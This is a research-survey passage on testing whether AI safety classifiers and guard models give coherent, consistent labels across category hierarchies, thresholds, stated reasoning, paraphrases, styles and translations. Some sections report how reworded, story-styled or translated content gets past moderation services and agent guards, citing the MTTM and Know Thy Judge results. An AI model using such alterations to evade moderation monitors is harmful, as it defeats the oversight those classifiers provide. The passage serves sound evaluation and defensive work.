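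Comparing two classifiers is also difficult because they may use the same name for different categories. In the definitions that Egal and Taskin collected, the self-harm category of Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, covers responses that enable, encourage or endorse self-harm. The matching category in NVIDIA's Aegis also includes expressions of intent. If Aegis flags "I'm going to hurt myself tonight" and Llama Guard doesn't, both can be correct under their own definitions.

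Labelling conventions can also produce inconsistent flags. Markov and colleagues tried to make categories and subcategories as mutually exclusive as possible, to reduce ambiguity for annotators. That is sensible, but if annotators give every item only its most specific label, a model trained on those labels would learn to flag graphic violence without flagging violence. Its output would match the labels exactly but break the constraint in the published definitions. A tester should therefore find out whether a flag means that an item belongs to the category or that the category describes it best.

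### Labels that exclude each other

The simplest exclusion is between "safe" and any harm category. *THINKGUARD* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows an output from Llama Guard 2 that violates it. A user had asked how to avoid leaving evidence when committing a crime, and the chatbot had given advice. Llama Guard 2 returned "unsafe" and a category code, then repeated the word "safe" over and over.

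Wen and colleagues give examples of such conflicts but no rate. In this one, an application that reads the first line of the output would block the reply, while one that reads the last word would let it through. The contradiction may come from the model getting stuck repeating a word, as language models sometimes do, rather than from two competing judgments. The output is still unreliable, but the remedy may be to stop the model after its first verdict instead of retraining it to recognise harm.

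A clearer conflict between judgments appears in *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026). The paper's small classifier checks agents' actions against policies that an operator can edit without retraining the model. One part of the model chooses between "compliant" and "violation", and another chooses between "safe" and "unsafe". In the tests of rule changes, both answers depended on the same rule, so "compliant" and "unsafe" could not both be correct.

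One test cut an agent's data retention limit from 90 days to 30. Six actions that had been allowed now broke the rule. The model called all six compliant but unsafe. It gave the same two answers for six other actions that kept data for only 14 days, which was allowed under both limits. The safety answer was right for the first six actions and the compliance answer was right for the other six, so always accepting the stricter answer would have resolved only half of these contradictions correctly.

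The test showed that the same edit can affect two outputs of a single model differently, and that testing either output alone would miss the conflict. It used only 60 actions across five kinds of rule, all constructed by the researchers, so it can't show how often such conflicts occur in practice.

Other pairs of labels can both be correct even though they seem contradictory. WildGuard classifies whether a request is harmful, whether the response is a refusal, and whether the response is harmful. A response can be both a refusal and harmful if, for example, a chatbot refuses a request and then insults the user, or declines to give instructions but reveals the key detail while explaining why. OpenAI also warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. This combination of labels is a good reason for a person to check the response, but it doesn't prove that the classifier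 made an error.

Two labels can also seem to conflict when they are answers to different questions. Jev-Guard decides in a separate step whether an agent may carry out an action. An investigator may have permission to save a phishing email as evidence, so "unsafe" for the email and "allowed" for the action can both be correct. Before treating two labels as mutually exclusive, a tester has to check that they apply to the same thing and are based on the same standard.

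### From labels to scores

The same constraints apply to scores if the scores are meant as probabilities. When category A implies category B, every case in which A applies is also a case in which B applies, so A can't be more probable. When A and B exclude each other, their probabilities can't add up to more than 1:

$$A \text{ implies } B: \; P(A) \le P(B) \qquad\qquad A \text{ excludes } B: \; P(A) + P(B) \le 1$$

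A tester should leave out categories that don't apply to the input, or the results will include apparent violations of the first rule like one in OpenAI's documentation. In the example of the still from the war film, harassment/threatening scores 0.0022 and its parent, harassment, scores 0.0012. The other six subcategories all score below their parents. Both harassment categories accept only text, and the service lists no input type for either score, so neither score is an assessment of the film. The documentation also states that unsupported categories score 0 for an image, which doesn't match the example.

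A model that computes each category's score separately can easily give a subcategory a higher score than its parent, unless something else ties the scores together. The original OpenAI model had eight output layers, one per category. Markov and colleagues found that this kept the categories from interfering with each other better than a single shared layer did. Some designs rule out particular violations. When Jev-Guard must choose one option from a list, it uses a function called softmax, which makes the scores add up to 1, so the scores of exclusive options can't total more than 1. When several labels may apply, it scores each one independently and returns all those that score at least 0.5, so it could return two exclusive labels.

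A violation in scores proves less than a violation in labels. If a friendly text message scored 0.0022 for harassment/threatening and 0.0012 for harassment, at least one score would be wrong as a probability. Yet the service would flag neither category, and both labels would be right. A score violation becomes a label violation only if the subcategory's score reaches its threshold and the parent's score doesn't.

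### Contradictions caused by thresholds

Conversely, coherent scores can produce contradictory flags. Suppose a forum uses a threshold of 0.40 for hate/threatening, because missing a threat is serious, and 0.70 for hate, because users complain when it removes heated arguments. The table below shows four messages it might receive.

| Message | hate/threatening (threshold 0.40) | hate (threshold 0.70) | Scores coherent? | Flags coherent? |
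|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45, flagged | 0.62, not flagged | Yes | No |
| B | 0.30, not flagged | 0.20, not flagged | No | Yes |
| C | 0.90, flagged | 0.80, flagged | No | Yes |
| D | 0.60, flagged | 0.50, not flagged | No | No |

For message A, the model gives hate a higher probability than threatening hate, as logic requires, so the contradiction comes entirely from the forum's thresholds. For messages B and C, the contradiction is in the model's probabilities, and a tester who looked only at the flags would miss it.

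Coherent scores can produce contradictory flags only if the subcategory's score reaches its threshold while the parent's equal or higher score stays below its own:

$$t_{\text{sub}} \le s_{\text{sub}} \le s_{\text{parent}} < t_{\text{parent}}$$

where s is a score and t a threshold. This is impossible unless the subcategory has the lower threshold. If both thresholds are equal, or the subcategory's is higher, every contradiction in the flags must come from a violation in the scores. Comparing the thresholds is therefore the quickest way to find out whether they could be to blame.

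Similarly, if the thresholds for two mutually exclusive categories add up to more than 1, coherent scores can't trigger both. With thresholds of 0.40 for "safe" and 0.35 for "violent", scores of 0.45 and 0.40 would trigger both labels, even though they are coherent because their sum, 0.85, is below 1.

The forum's thresholds aren't necessarily a mistake. If the scores are reliable probabilities, flagging is worthwhile when the expected cost of a miss exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm. That gives a threshold of

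$$t = \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a false alarm} + \text{cost of a miss}}$$

A threshold of 0.40 for threats is appropriate if a missed threat is 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, and a threshold of 0.70 for hate is appropriate if a false alarm is 2.3 times as bad as a miss. If both hold, it makes sense to send message A to the team that handles threats without removing it as hate. The flags then mark messages worth acting on, and the constraint between categories no longer applies to them. It applies again when someone reads the flags as labels, for example by counting hate flags to report how much hate speech the forum received. That count would leave out message A and every other threat like it.

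The forum could prevent the contradiction by lowering the hate threshold to 0.40, but this would cause more false alarms about hate. Raising the other threshold to 0.70 would also work, though the forum would miss more threats. It could also keep both thresholds and switch on the parent flag whenever it flags a subcategory, which is the simplest form of enforcement.

*OpenAI Moderation* describes Mozilla.ai's wrapper, which uses a single threshold for all categories. If the scores are coherent, this threshold can't create a contradiction, because a parent category always passes it when the subcategory does. The wrapper's output can still contain a contradiction from OpenAI's own flags when the parent's score is below the threshold.

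### Measuring contradictions in a moderation service

The accuracy figures that developers publish for each category don't measure how often the categories contradict each other. OpenAI's note on the moderation model reports each category's AUPRC, which measures how well the scores separate content that belongs to the category from content that doesn't, across all thresholds. A perfect AUPRC is 1. Harassment gets 0.832 and harassment/threatening gets 0.637. All seven subcategories do worse than their parents, though this may be partly because their content is rarer, which tends to lower AUPRC.

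The violation rate depends on whether the errors in the two categories fall on the same messages. For example, a classifier might be given 100 messages that are all threatening harassment, and flag 80 for harassment/threatening and 80 for harassment. If it misses the same 20 in both categories, there are no violations. If it misses a different 20 in each, the 20 messages it flags only for harassment/threatening are violations, which is a quarter of its flags for that subcategory. Its accuracy on these messages is 80% for each category in both cases.

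A direct test would be cheap, because the service is free. The tester would start with the four implications that follow from the definitions and collect messages that the service flags for each subcategory. The main result would be the share of those messages that it doesn't flag for the parent category. Counting the subcategory scores that exceed the parent's by more than a stated margin would show whether thresholds or scores are responsible for these violations. Reviewers who hadn't seen the flags would then label the violating messages, to separate cases where the service missed the parent category from false alarms in the subcategory. The tester should also record the date and model version, since OpenAI keeps upgrading the service.

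If the service flagged 300 messages for hate/threatening and also flagged all of them for hate, the true violation rate among such messages would probably be below 1 percent. Finding enough messages would be the main difficulty. Markov and colleagues found hateful content with threats in only 0.017 percent of sampled user prompts, so it would take about 1.8 million random prompts to find 300 examples.

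A company could take the flagged messages from its own logs. An outside researcher would need a public dataset with a higher share of harmful content, such as the one that Markov and colleagues released. Such a dataset would be enough to find contradictions and study their causes, but the contradiction rate measured on it might not apply to live traffic.

### Splitting and merging categories

When operators split a category or merge two, the change creates implications between the old labels and the new ones. If an action belonged to "credential access" before a split, it must belong to one of the new subtypes afterwards, provided the subtypes cover the whole category. If two categories merge, everything in either must belong to the combined one.

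Hu and colleagues tested both changes on 24 agent actions. The model labelled 23 correctly with the original categories and 20 after the split. Only four actions needed one of the new subtypes, and the model got all four wrong. One of them read a file of passwords. Its label should have changed from "credential access" to "password file access", but the model called it "benign workspace action". The decline in overall accuracy seems modest because the model labelled the other 20 actions correctly.

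Merging should have been easier, because the old label determines the new one. Yet the model labelled only 16 of the 24 actions correctly after the merge. At least seven actions must therefore have gone from a correct label to an incorrect one, although the actions hadn't changed. The sample is too small for a reliable rate, but a failure of this size is a good reason to test a classifier again after any change to its categories.

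### Rules that depend on other rules

Written policies contain more complicated relations than parent and subcategory. An exception can cancel a rule, and a condition can make a rule stricter. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models handle such policies. It paired 1,000 conversations with policies at three levels of difficulty and asked each model to list every rule the conversation broke. An answer counted as an exact match only if the whole list was correct.

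At the first level, policies had 16 rules on average, and the model could judge each one separately. The second level added exceptions and conditions, which raised the average to 29 rules. One privacy policy, for instance, requires a chatbot to say that its guidance isn't legal advice. An exception cancels that requirement when the user is under deadline pressure, but the chatbot must then tell the user to stop collecting data until lawyers approve. The third level expressed similar policies in invented terms, so models couldn't rely on safety rules learned in training.

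GPT-5.5, the best general model overall, matched the full list in 54.0 percent of cases at the first level, 35.3 percent at the second and 12.9 percent at the third. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss-safeguard model fell from 38.6 percent at the first level to 2.0 percent at the second and 0.2 percent at the third.

Part of the decline comes from having more rules to judge. If a model judged every rule independently and with the same accuracy at both levels, going from 16 rules to 29 would reduce GPT-5.5's exact matches from 54 percent to about 33 percent. It achieved 35.3 percent, so these results are weak evidence that dependencies make the task much harder for GPT-5.5. The same calculation predicts about 18 percent for the safeguard model, far above its actual 2.0 percent. The calculation is rough, since errors on related rules aren't independent and some rules are much easier than others. Still,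 the safeguard model's gap is too large for the number of rules to explain.

A second experiment points to the likely cause. Zhang and colleagues asked about one rule at a time and gave the model the relevant parts of the policy. The safeguard model's exact matches at the second level rose from 2.0 to 42.3 percent. It could apply most of the rules but couldn't work through the whole policy at once. Asking about each rule separately may be worth the extra computation for a developer using this model, though nothing then forces the answers to be coherent.

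SafePyramid compares answers with an answer key and doesn't count contradictions, and an answer can be wrong without contradicting itself. At the second level, most models' errors involved exceptions. A common mistake was to notice a phrase that resembled an exception's condition, overlook the context that ruled it out, and wrongly cancel the original rule. A test for contradictions would miss this mistake because the resulting list is still consistent, with the exception applied and the original rule cancelled.

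### Reasons that contradict the verdict

Some guard models write out their reasons before or after the verdict, which adds the constraint that the verdict should follow from the reasons. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to break it. In under-enforcement, the model identifies a risk of harm in its reasoning but calls the content safe, which can let harmful content through. In over-enforcement, the reasoning supports a harmless reading but the verdict is "unsafe", which can block harmless content.

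Wang and colleagues trained a guard model to avoid both kinds of contradiction. A larger model wrote reasons for known correct verdicts, and the researchers kept the examples in which the reasons applied the policy properly and supported the verdict. They trained the guard model on these examples, then adjusted it to keep the internal activity associated with reasoning closely linked to the activity associated with the verdict. Both kinds of contradiction became less common. The larger version of the guard model had an average F1 score of 81.58 on five benchmarks of harmful prompts, compared with 80.82 for an earlier reasoning guard of similar size. F1 balances misses against false alarms, and a perfect score is 100.

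The experiments also show that higher consistency doesn't always bring higher accuracy. On prompts, a standard training method called direct preference optimisation scored higher on consistency than Wang and colleagues' method (9.65 against 9.36) but lower on F1 (80.69 against 81.58). Two partial versions of their method had almost the same consistency, 9.11 and 9.13, but F1 scores of 81.10 and 75.90.

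The consistency score averages two automated ratings, one for whether the reasons apply the policy correctly and one for whether the verdict follows from those reasons. A good rating for the reasons can partly hide a verdict that contradicts them. The researchers also used this score to select the training examples, so a higher score after training is weaker evidence of progress than a gain on an independent measure would be. Human-checked counts of under-enforcement and over-enforcement would be easier to interpret.

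Whether a guard model gives its verdict or its explanation first affects what agreement between the two means. Wen and colleagues trained one model to give its verdict first and another to explain first. With 15,000 training examples, the verdict-first model was more accurate, at 81.2 percent against 78.1 percent. But reasons written after a verdict can't have influenced it, and the model might have justified whichever verdict it gave. Their agreement with the verdict is therefore weak evidence that the verdict is sound.

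Reasons can also support a wrong verdict when they leave out the fact that makes it wrong. *GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that process images and text can judge the safety of instructions for a household robot. Each of its 1,512 pairs combines one picture with two instructions, one safe and one dangerous. In one example, the robot can safely light a candle on the coffee table, but lighting it and putting it on the windowsill is dangerous because the curtains are nearby. The models had to describe what they saw, state the relevant knowledge and predict the outcome before giving a verdict.

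The two instructions in a pair have opposite correct labels, so giving both the same verdict is a contradiction, and exactly one of the verdicts is wrong. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, gave the same verdict on 82.2 percent of pairs, so at least 41.1 percent of its verdicts had to be wrong. The actual figure was 43.2 percent. The 13 models in the main comparison judged both instructions correctly in an average of 24.1 percent of pairs. They approved 88.1 percent of the safe instructions but flagged only 30.1 percent of the dangerous ones.

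Lu and colleagues examined the models' reasons and traced most of the errors to missed details that made one instruction dangerous and the other safe. Comparing the verdicts on the two instructions would catch the mistake, but checking the verdict against the reasons would not, because reasons that never mention the curtains are consistent with a verdict of "safe".

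## The same content in different words or languages

Whether a message is harmful depends on what it means, so rewording or translating it should not change the label a classifier gives it. Testing this takes more work than comparing two category flags in one output, because the tester must first produce a second version that should get the same label.

### How a paraphrase test works

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested guard models in four steps:

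1. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote several paraphrases of each chatbot response in the test.
2. The same model judged whether each paraphrase kept the original meaning, and the researchers discarded those that failed.
3. The guard model scored the original and the remaining paraphrases from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), the reverse of OpenAI's scale.
4. The researchers counted a label flip if any paraphrase fell on the other side of the 0.5 threshold from the original.

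In one example, a guard model gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41. Both are harmless refusals and deserve the same label, which is all the constraint requires, even though only the second implies that the request was unsafe.

A response counts as flipped if even one paraphrase gets a different verdict, so the flip rate rises with the number of paraphrases. If each paraphrase had an independent 5 percent chance of getting a different verdict, 40 percent of responses would flip with ten paraphrases and 64 percent with twenty. This makes it hard to compare flip rates from tests that use different numbers of paraphrases.

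A paraphrase that changes the meaning can produce a false violation. In Pinneri and Louizos's test, Llama Guard 3 8B scored "Don't let anyone in" at 0.21 and the paraphrase "Prevent any unauthorized access" at 0.90. The responses came from prompts in a hate speech dataset, where the first sentence could be a call to keep out immigrants, while the second is ordinary security advice. Both verdicts may be right, but the test counts the difference as a violation.

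*From Untestable to Testable* (2026), on metamorphic testing of language models, notes that a similarity check becomes part of the oracle. Errors in the check then become errors in the test. Pinneri and Louizos tested their filter on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Only 64 percent of the pairs it accepted were similar enough to count as paraphrases.

That result is less alarming than it sounds because only about a quarter of those 1,379 pairs were paraphrases. The filter accepted 57 percent of the true paraphrases and about 10 percent of the other pairs. If 90 percent of a language model's attempts at paraphrase are good, a filter with these error rates would accept a set in which only about 2 percent are bad. The real share is probably higher, because a failed paraphrase is harder to spot than an unrelated sentence. Even at 2 percent, nearly one in five sets of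 ten paraphrases would contain a bad one.

### An early test of moderation services

*MTTM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested moderation services from Google, Baidu and Huawei, along with two academic models. The researchers first read 2,000 real messages and found 1,476 toxic ones. In 121 of these, the writer seemed to have altered the text to get past moderation. The researchers derived eleven kinds of alteration from such messages and applied them to toxic messages that each service had already flagged. Their error-finding rate is the share of altered messages that the service let through.

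With the alteration that worked best on each system, the rate reached 83.9 percent for Google's service, just over 50 percent for Baidu's, 82.5 percent for Huawei's and 91.2 percent for the academic models. Baidu's and Huawei's services caught every message under some of the other alterations. The services may have changed in the several years since then.

Failing to flag an altered message counts as an error only if the message is still toxic. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 44 percent of the test cases from leading methods were false alarms because the alteration had changed the meaning or broken the grammar. They therefore had two annotators rate 1,100 of their own altered messages from 1 (not toxic) to 5 (toxic). The average was 4.51, so at most about 16 percent of the ratings could have been 2 or lower. That is reassuring overall, but the average covers all types of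 alteration, and the ones that fooled the services most often might also have been the hardest for people to recognise as toxic.

The error-finding rate excludes messages that a service missed in their original wording. Google's service flagged only 168 of 537 original sexual messages, so the test excluded the other 369. If a service flagged none of the original messages, its rate would be undefined.

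Wang and colleagues also retrained an abuse detector after adding 300 altered messages that had fooled it to its training data, with the label "toxic". The share of altered messages that fooled the detector had ranged from 12 to 81 percent, depending on the kind of alteration, and fell to between 0 and 6 percent. Its accuracy on ordinary messages barely changed, from 91.5 to 91.2 percent. The retrained detector was tested only on kinds of alteration it had already seen, so the experiment doesn't show how it would handle new ones.

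### Changes of style that people see through

People can miss a harmful message in an unusual style too, so a fair test should check that the new style doesn't change human judgments. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) did this in *Know Thy Judge* with 100 chatbot responses, half of them harmful. A language model rewrote each response as a bulleted list, as news and as a story. Human annotators who hadn't seen the original labels then labelled the rewrites, and 99 to 100 percent of their labels matched the originals.

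Three of the four classifiers missed more harmful responses when these were written as stories. The miss rate rose from 12 to 36 percent for the HarmBench classifier, from 50 to 70 percent for ShieldGemma, and from 2 to 12 percent for WildGuard. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer but raised more false alarms. All four were slightly more accurate when responses were written as bulleted lists.

WildGuard missed five more harmful responses, which is weak evidence on its own because there were only 50. HarmBench missed twelve more, and false violations can explain almost none of that increase because the annotators' labels hardly changed.

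### Flip rates in six guard models

Pinneri and Louizos tested two sizes each of Llama Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and Google's ShieldGemma. They grouped the responses into bands by the score each received in its original wording, then calculated a flip rate for each band.

| Guard model | Confidently safe (0.75 to 1) | Ambiguous (between 0.25 and 0.75) | Confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
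| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.25% | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.80% | 76.9% | 75.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 0.06% | 23.6% | 60.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 0.77% | 48.6% | 35.7% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.58% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.49% | 51.4% | 53.1% |

Flips in the ambiguous band are unsurprising because a small change in score can cross the threshold, but a flip in either outer band requires a change of at least 0.25. Half of the responses that Llama Guard 3 8B confidently labeled unsafe had at least one paraphrase that got the opposite verdict. This happened only once in 400 responses that it confidently labeled safe.

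Pinneri and Louizos don't report how many responses fell in each band. The percentages suggest that the unsafe bands were small, because Granite Guardian 2B's 35.71 percent matches 5 out of 14 and ShieldGemma 2B's 53.12 percent matches 17 out of 32, though larger groups could give the same percentages. If Granite Guardian 2B flipped on 5 of 14 responses, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 13 to 65 percent. The safe bands must have been much larger, because a rate of 0.06 percent requires at least about 1,500 responses.

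Pinneri and Louizos report an average flip rate of 44.5 percent for Llama Guard 3 8B. This average gives the three bands equal weight regardless of their size, so the share of all responses that flipped could be much lower. If 9,900 of 10,000 responses were confidently safe and 100 confidently unsafe, the rates in the table would give about 25 flips in the first group and 50 in the second, or less than 1 percent overall.

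The gap between the bands has at least two possible explanations besides poor recognition of harmful content. Where most responses are harmless, many unsafe scores may be false alarms caused by a single phrase, which a paraphrase would remove. Language models may also soften offensive text when they paraphrase it, and if the result is harmless, its new label is correct. They seem to make harmless text toxic much less often. Having people label the paraphrases that flipped from unsafe to safe would distinguish between these explanations.

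Hand-written paraphrases avoid the second problem. Pinneri and Louizos wrote a set of refusals and scored each one as an answer to many different prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B gave "Let's move on to another topic, shall we?" an average score of 0.96, but for at least one prompt that refusal scored 0.98 lower than a standard one. Declining to answer is harmless whatever the prompt, so this gap is a clear error. The high average suggests that such errors are uncommon.

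### Training a guard model to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guard models to give all paraphrases in a set similar scores. The method needs no human labels. For each set, it computes a single target from the model's own scores and adjusts the model to bring every score closer to the target. The loss, which training tries to minimise, is the average distance from the target:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat{p}|$$

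Here the p's are the scores of the n paraphrases and p̂ is the target. The researchers compared three targets: the mean, the median, and a "skew-aware" target that depends on how the scores are spread.

To compute the skew-aware target, the method converts the scores to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and checks whether the upper or lower half is more spread out. If a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, which lies within the lower group. If a few score much lower, the target is the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetric, the target is the 40th percentile, slightly to the unsafe side of the median.

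Suppose a model scores five paraphrases 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.85 and 0.95. The three lowest scores are unsafe verdicts, but the mean is 0.51, so training towards it would train the model to label all five safe. The median (0.30) and the skew-aware target (0.25) both keep the majority verdict of unsafe.

The mean target produced the fewest flips but lowered accuracy. In the larger models, it reduced the flip rate in the ambiguous band to 13.8 percent on average, compared with 28.7 percent for the skew-aware target. Accuracy fell by about 0.7 percent of its original value with the mean target and rose by 2.75 percent with the skew-aware one. Pinneri and Louizos explain that averaging pushed scores so far towards safe that in some models no response remained in the confidently unsafe band. Responses that initially score as unsafe often have paraphrases that score as safe, so averaging moves the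 whole set towards safe. Flips then become rare because the model gives nearly every response the same verdict.

Their explanation may be incomplete. For the smaller models, the mean target also left no flip rate to report for the confidently safe band, which suggests that at least one model's scores bunched together in the middle instead of just rising. The loss also has the same weakness as the violation rate, because a model that gave every input the same score would have a loss of zero. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) prevents this by adding a second term to the loss that rewards correct answers, but this requires labelled examples.

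The next table shows each guard model before and after training with the skew-aware target. Accuracy is measured on BeaverTails, a benchmark of human-labeled chatbot responses.

| Guard model | Flips among responses rated unsafe | Flips among responses rated safe | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59.1% → 50.0% | 0.5% → 1.6% | 72.5% → 74.5% | 0.26 → 0.18 |
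| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79.5% → 36.8% | 1.3% → 2.9% | 68.7% → 72.0% | 0.28 → 0.19 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 79.7% → 65.4% | 1.5% → 2.3% | 80.8% → 82.9% | 0.09 → 0.13 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 67.4% → 46.8% | 4.3% → 3.6% | 79.9% → 79.8% | 0.05 → 0.09 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.4% → 35.7% | 1.1% → 1.8% | 47.7% → 49.1% | 0.48 → 0.44 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.6% → 33.8% | 0.8% → 3.6% | 48.0% → 49.1% | 0.48 → 0.42 |

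The flip rates here come from splitting responses at 0.5 instead of into three bands, because a banded rate can fall without any verdict changing. Pinneri and Louizos show this with temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's log-odds by the same number and so can't move a score across 0.5. It still cut ShieldGemma 2B's flip rate in the ambiguous band from 51 to 3 percent, just by moving responses between bands.

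Training reduced flips among responses rated unsafe in all six models, but increased them among responses rated safe in five. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the flip rate fell by about 9 percentage points among unsafe ratings and rose by about 1 among safe ones. If neither group changed in size, total flips increased as long as safe ratings outnumbered unsafe ones by more than about nine to one, which seems likely given how few responses the model appears to have rated unsafe. The paper's headline reduction of about 58 percent would not show such an increase because it gives each of the three bands equal weight.

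Accuracy rose in five of the six models, and by an average of 1.6 percentage points across all six. This is the best evidence that the training did more than suppress disagreement, because accuracy was measured against human labels from BeaverTails that the training never used. But a consistent model can still be inaccurate. After training, ShieldGemma 2B had the lowest flip rate by the banded average, yet it was right only 49 percent of the time.

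Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model is 90 percent confident in its verdicts, about 90 percent of them are correct. The error fell for the Llama Guard and ShieldGemma models but rose for both Granite Guardian models, which had the lowest errors to begin with.

Pinneri and Louizos suggest a deep connection between consistency and calibration. A simpler explanation is that training moved scores away from 0 and 1, which improves calibration only for models that start out overconfident. The temperatures that gave the best calibration before and after training support this explanation. A temperature above 1 corrects overconfidence, and one below 1 corrects underconfidence. The best temperature fell from 5 to about 3 for Llama Guard, and from about 1 to between 0.57 and 0.75 for Granite Guardian, so training had made the well-calibrated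 Granite Guardian models underconfident.

Two examples show how training can correct one verdict and make another wrong. Llama Guard 3 8B originally rated as safe both a sentence claiming that women avoid computer science because it is hard (a score of 0.94) and a paraphrase of it (0.90). These verdicts were consistent but arguably wrong. After training, the scores fell to 0.44 and 0.40, and both sentences were rated unsafe. In the second example, the model originally rated "Prevent any unauthorized access" as safe but "Don't let anyone in" as unsafe. Training made the two verdicts consistent by lowering the first sentence's score from 0.90 to 0.44, so a harmless sentence was now rated unsafe.

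Pinneri and Louizos tested whether the training carried over to new wording by having responses rewritten in four styles that weren't used in the training: Shakespearean, legal, overly dramatic and pirate talk. Flip rates fell in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and band. Three of the four increases were in the confidently safe band, where the rate rose from 6.5 to 10.0 percent for Llama Guard 3 8B, from 13.3 to 17.0 percent for Llama Guard 3 1B, and from 18.9 to 26.9 percent for Granite Guardian 8B. The fourth was in the ambiguous band, where Granite Guardian 8B's rate rose from 68.9 to 72.0 percent.

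Even the models that improved were much less stable on these styles than on ordinary paraphrases. Before training, Granite Guardian 2B flipped on 0.8 percent of confidently safe responses with ordinary paraphrases. With the new styles, it flipped on 49 percent before training and 30 percent after. The method seems useful for variations like those in its training data, but it doesn't stop style from affecting a guard model's judgments.

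### LLM judges and edits that may change the label

An LLM judge's consistency depends on what it is asked to assess. Vishnubhotla and colleagues asked six judges six yes-or-no questions about each response: whether it was safe, was helpful, refused the request, explained its decision, gave enough warnings and handled cultural details properly. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the responses. The test had 300 requests for advice or decisions in areas such as lending and hiring, and 56 about violence, crime and similar harms.

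The researchers used Google Translate to translate every request and response into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. They also used GPT-4o-mini to edit each of the 300 advice responses in ten ways. The edits made the endorsement stronger or weaker, the tone more or less formal, the judgment explicit or implicit, and the text longer or shorter, and moved the verdict to the beginning or end.

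For requests about violence and crime, the judges were very consistent across languages on whether a response was a refusal, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.86 and 0.99. A refusal is easy to recognise in any language. Two of the six judges had an alpha below 0.2 for cultural sensitivity, which is much harder to define.

Raw agreement is a poor measure of how consistent the safety verdicts on the edited responses are. GPT-4o-mini's verdicts agreed 98.9 percent of the time and Gemma 3's agreed 98.2 percent, but their alphas were 0.13 and 0.63. These figures imply that GPT-4o-mini called roughly 0.7 percent of the responses unsafe and Gemma about 2.5 percent. Gemma mostly gave its unsafe verdicts to versions of the same responses, while GPT-4o-mini's were close to random. GPT-4o-mini was also judging its own writing, which may be why it called so few responses unsafe.

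Rare labels may also explain a result in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), which compared two LLM judges on responses from a DeepSeek model. The judges' agreement on unsafe verdicts (Cohen's kappa) was 0.21 in a pilot, where 1.0 percent of responses were unsafe, and 0.88 in the main experiment, where 4.4 percent were. The paper treats this explanation as only plausible.

A low alpha indicates a fault in the judge only if the edits preserve the correct label, and some of the ten edits probably don't. Suppose a chatbot assesses a loan applicant. "She may be suitable, based on limited information" is more cautious than "She is an excellent candidate". Under the judges' instructions, unsafe content can include advice in regulated areas where bad guidance could do harm, so a confident endorsement could be unsafe while a hedged one is safe, even if both rest on the same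 facts.

Shortening a response to one or two sentences can likewise remove its explanation or warnings, which changes the correct answers on those criteria. Consistent with this, Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on whether a response explained its decision agreed 98.7 percent of the time across translations, which keep the explanation, but only 77.6 percent across the edits. The other five judges' verdicts on this criterion also agreed less often across the edits than across translations.

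Vishnubhotla and colleagues pooled the results for the ten edits and didn't have people check the edits thoroughly, so nobody can tell how many of the disagreements are errors. Changes in tone and order are reasonable tests of invariance for the safety criterion. Changes in the strength of an endorsement would work better as tests of monotonicity, because making advice more cautious should never change its label from safe to unsafe.

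In another of the study's disagreements, the English verdict was the wrong one. Asked to assess a loan applicant, a chatbot predicted a credit score in one sentence with no disclaimer. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the English response as safe but the Hindi translation as unsafe because it lacked a disclaimer. A human annotator agreed with the Hindi verdict. Developers who treat the English verdict as the standard would have replaced the correct verdict with the wrong one.

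### Translating only the user's request

Some classifiers check an AI agent's next action against what the user asked for. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested 19 of them on 1,220 recorded steps from 58 requests. They translated only the request and kept the agent's actions and all other text the same. To measure noise, they also changed only the spacing in the requests, and subtracted the rate at which this flipped the classifiers' verdicts from the rate for translations.

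Among the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the average excess flip rate was 1.5 percentage points for French, 2.1 for German, 3.1 for Turkish, 4.2 for Swahili and 4.4 for Amharic. Rewording the request in English had less effect, adding at most 1.4 points for any general-purpose model. The four models built specifically to check agents were the most sensitive to translation. One of them, ShieldAgent, changed 12.1 percent of its verdicts in Swahili, compared with 1.6 percent when only the spacing changed.

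The effect on a few requests was much larger than these averages. A guard called TS-Guard blocked 12 percent of the agent's 26 steps when a request for a hotel recommendation in Paris was in English, and 92 percent when it was in Turkish. The test had only 58 requests, so a few like this can change the average, and Demirkiran and Ernstberger warn that their intervals are probably too narrow.

The steps had correct labels, so the researchers could also check whether the changed verdicts were better or worse. Nemotron Nano 9B missed more unsafe actions in all five languages. ShieldAgent, the least consistent guard in the study, was more accurate when the request wasn't in English. Its false alarm rate, 44 percent in English, fell by 4 to 8 points in every other language, while its miss rate hardly changed.

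Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most accurate guard and almost never changed a verdict. It also gave the same 3,660 verdicts when the researchers removed the request. It could judge the actions from the agent's record alone, so its consistency in this test is no evidence that it understands Amharic.

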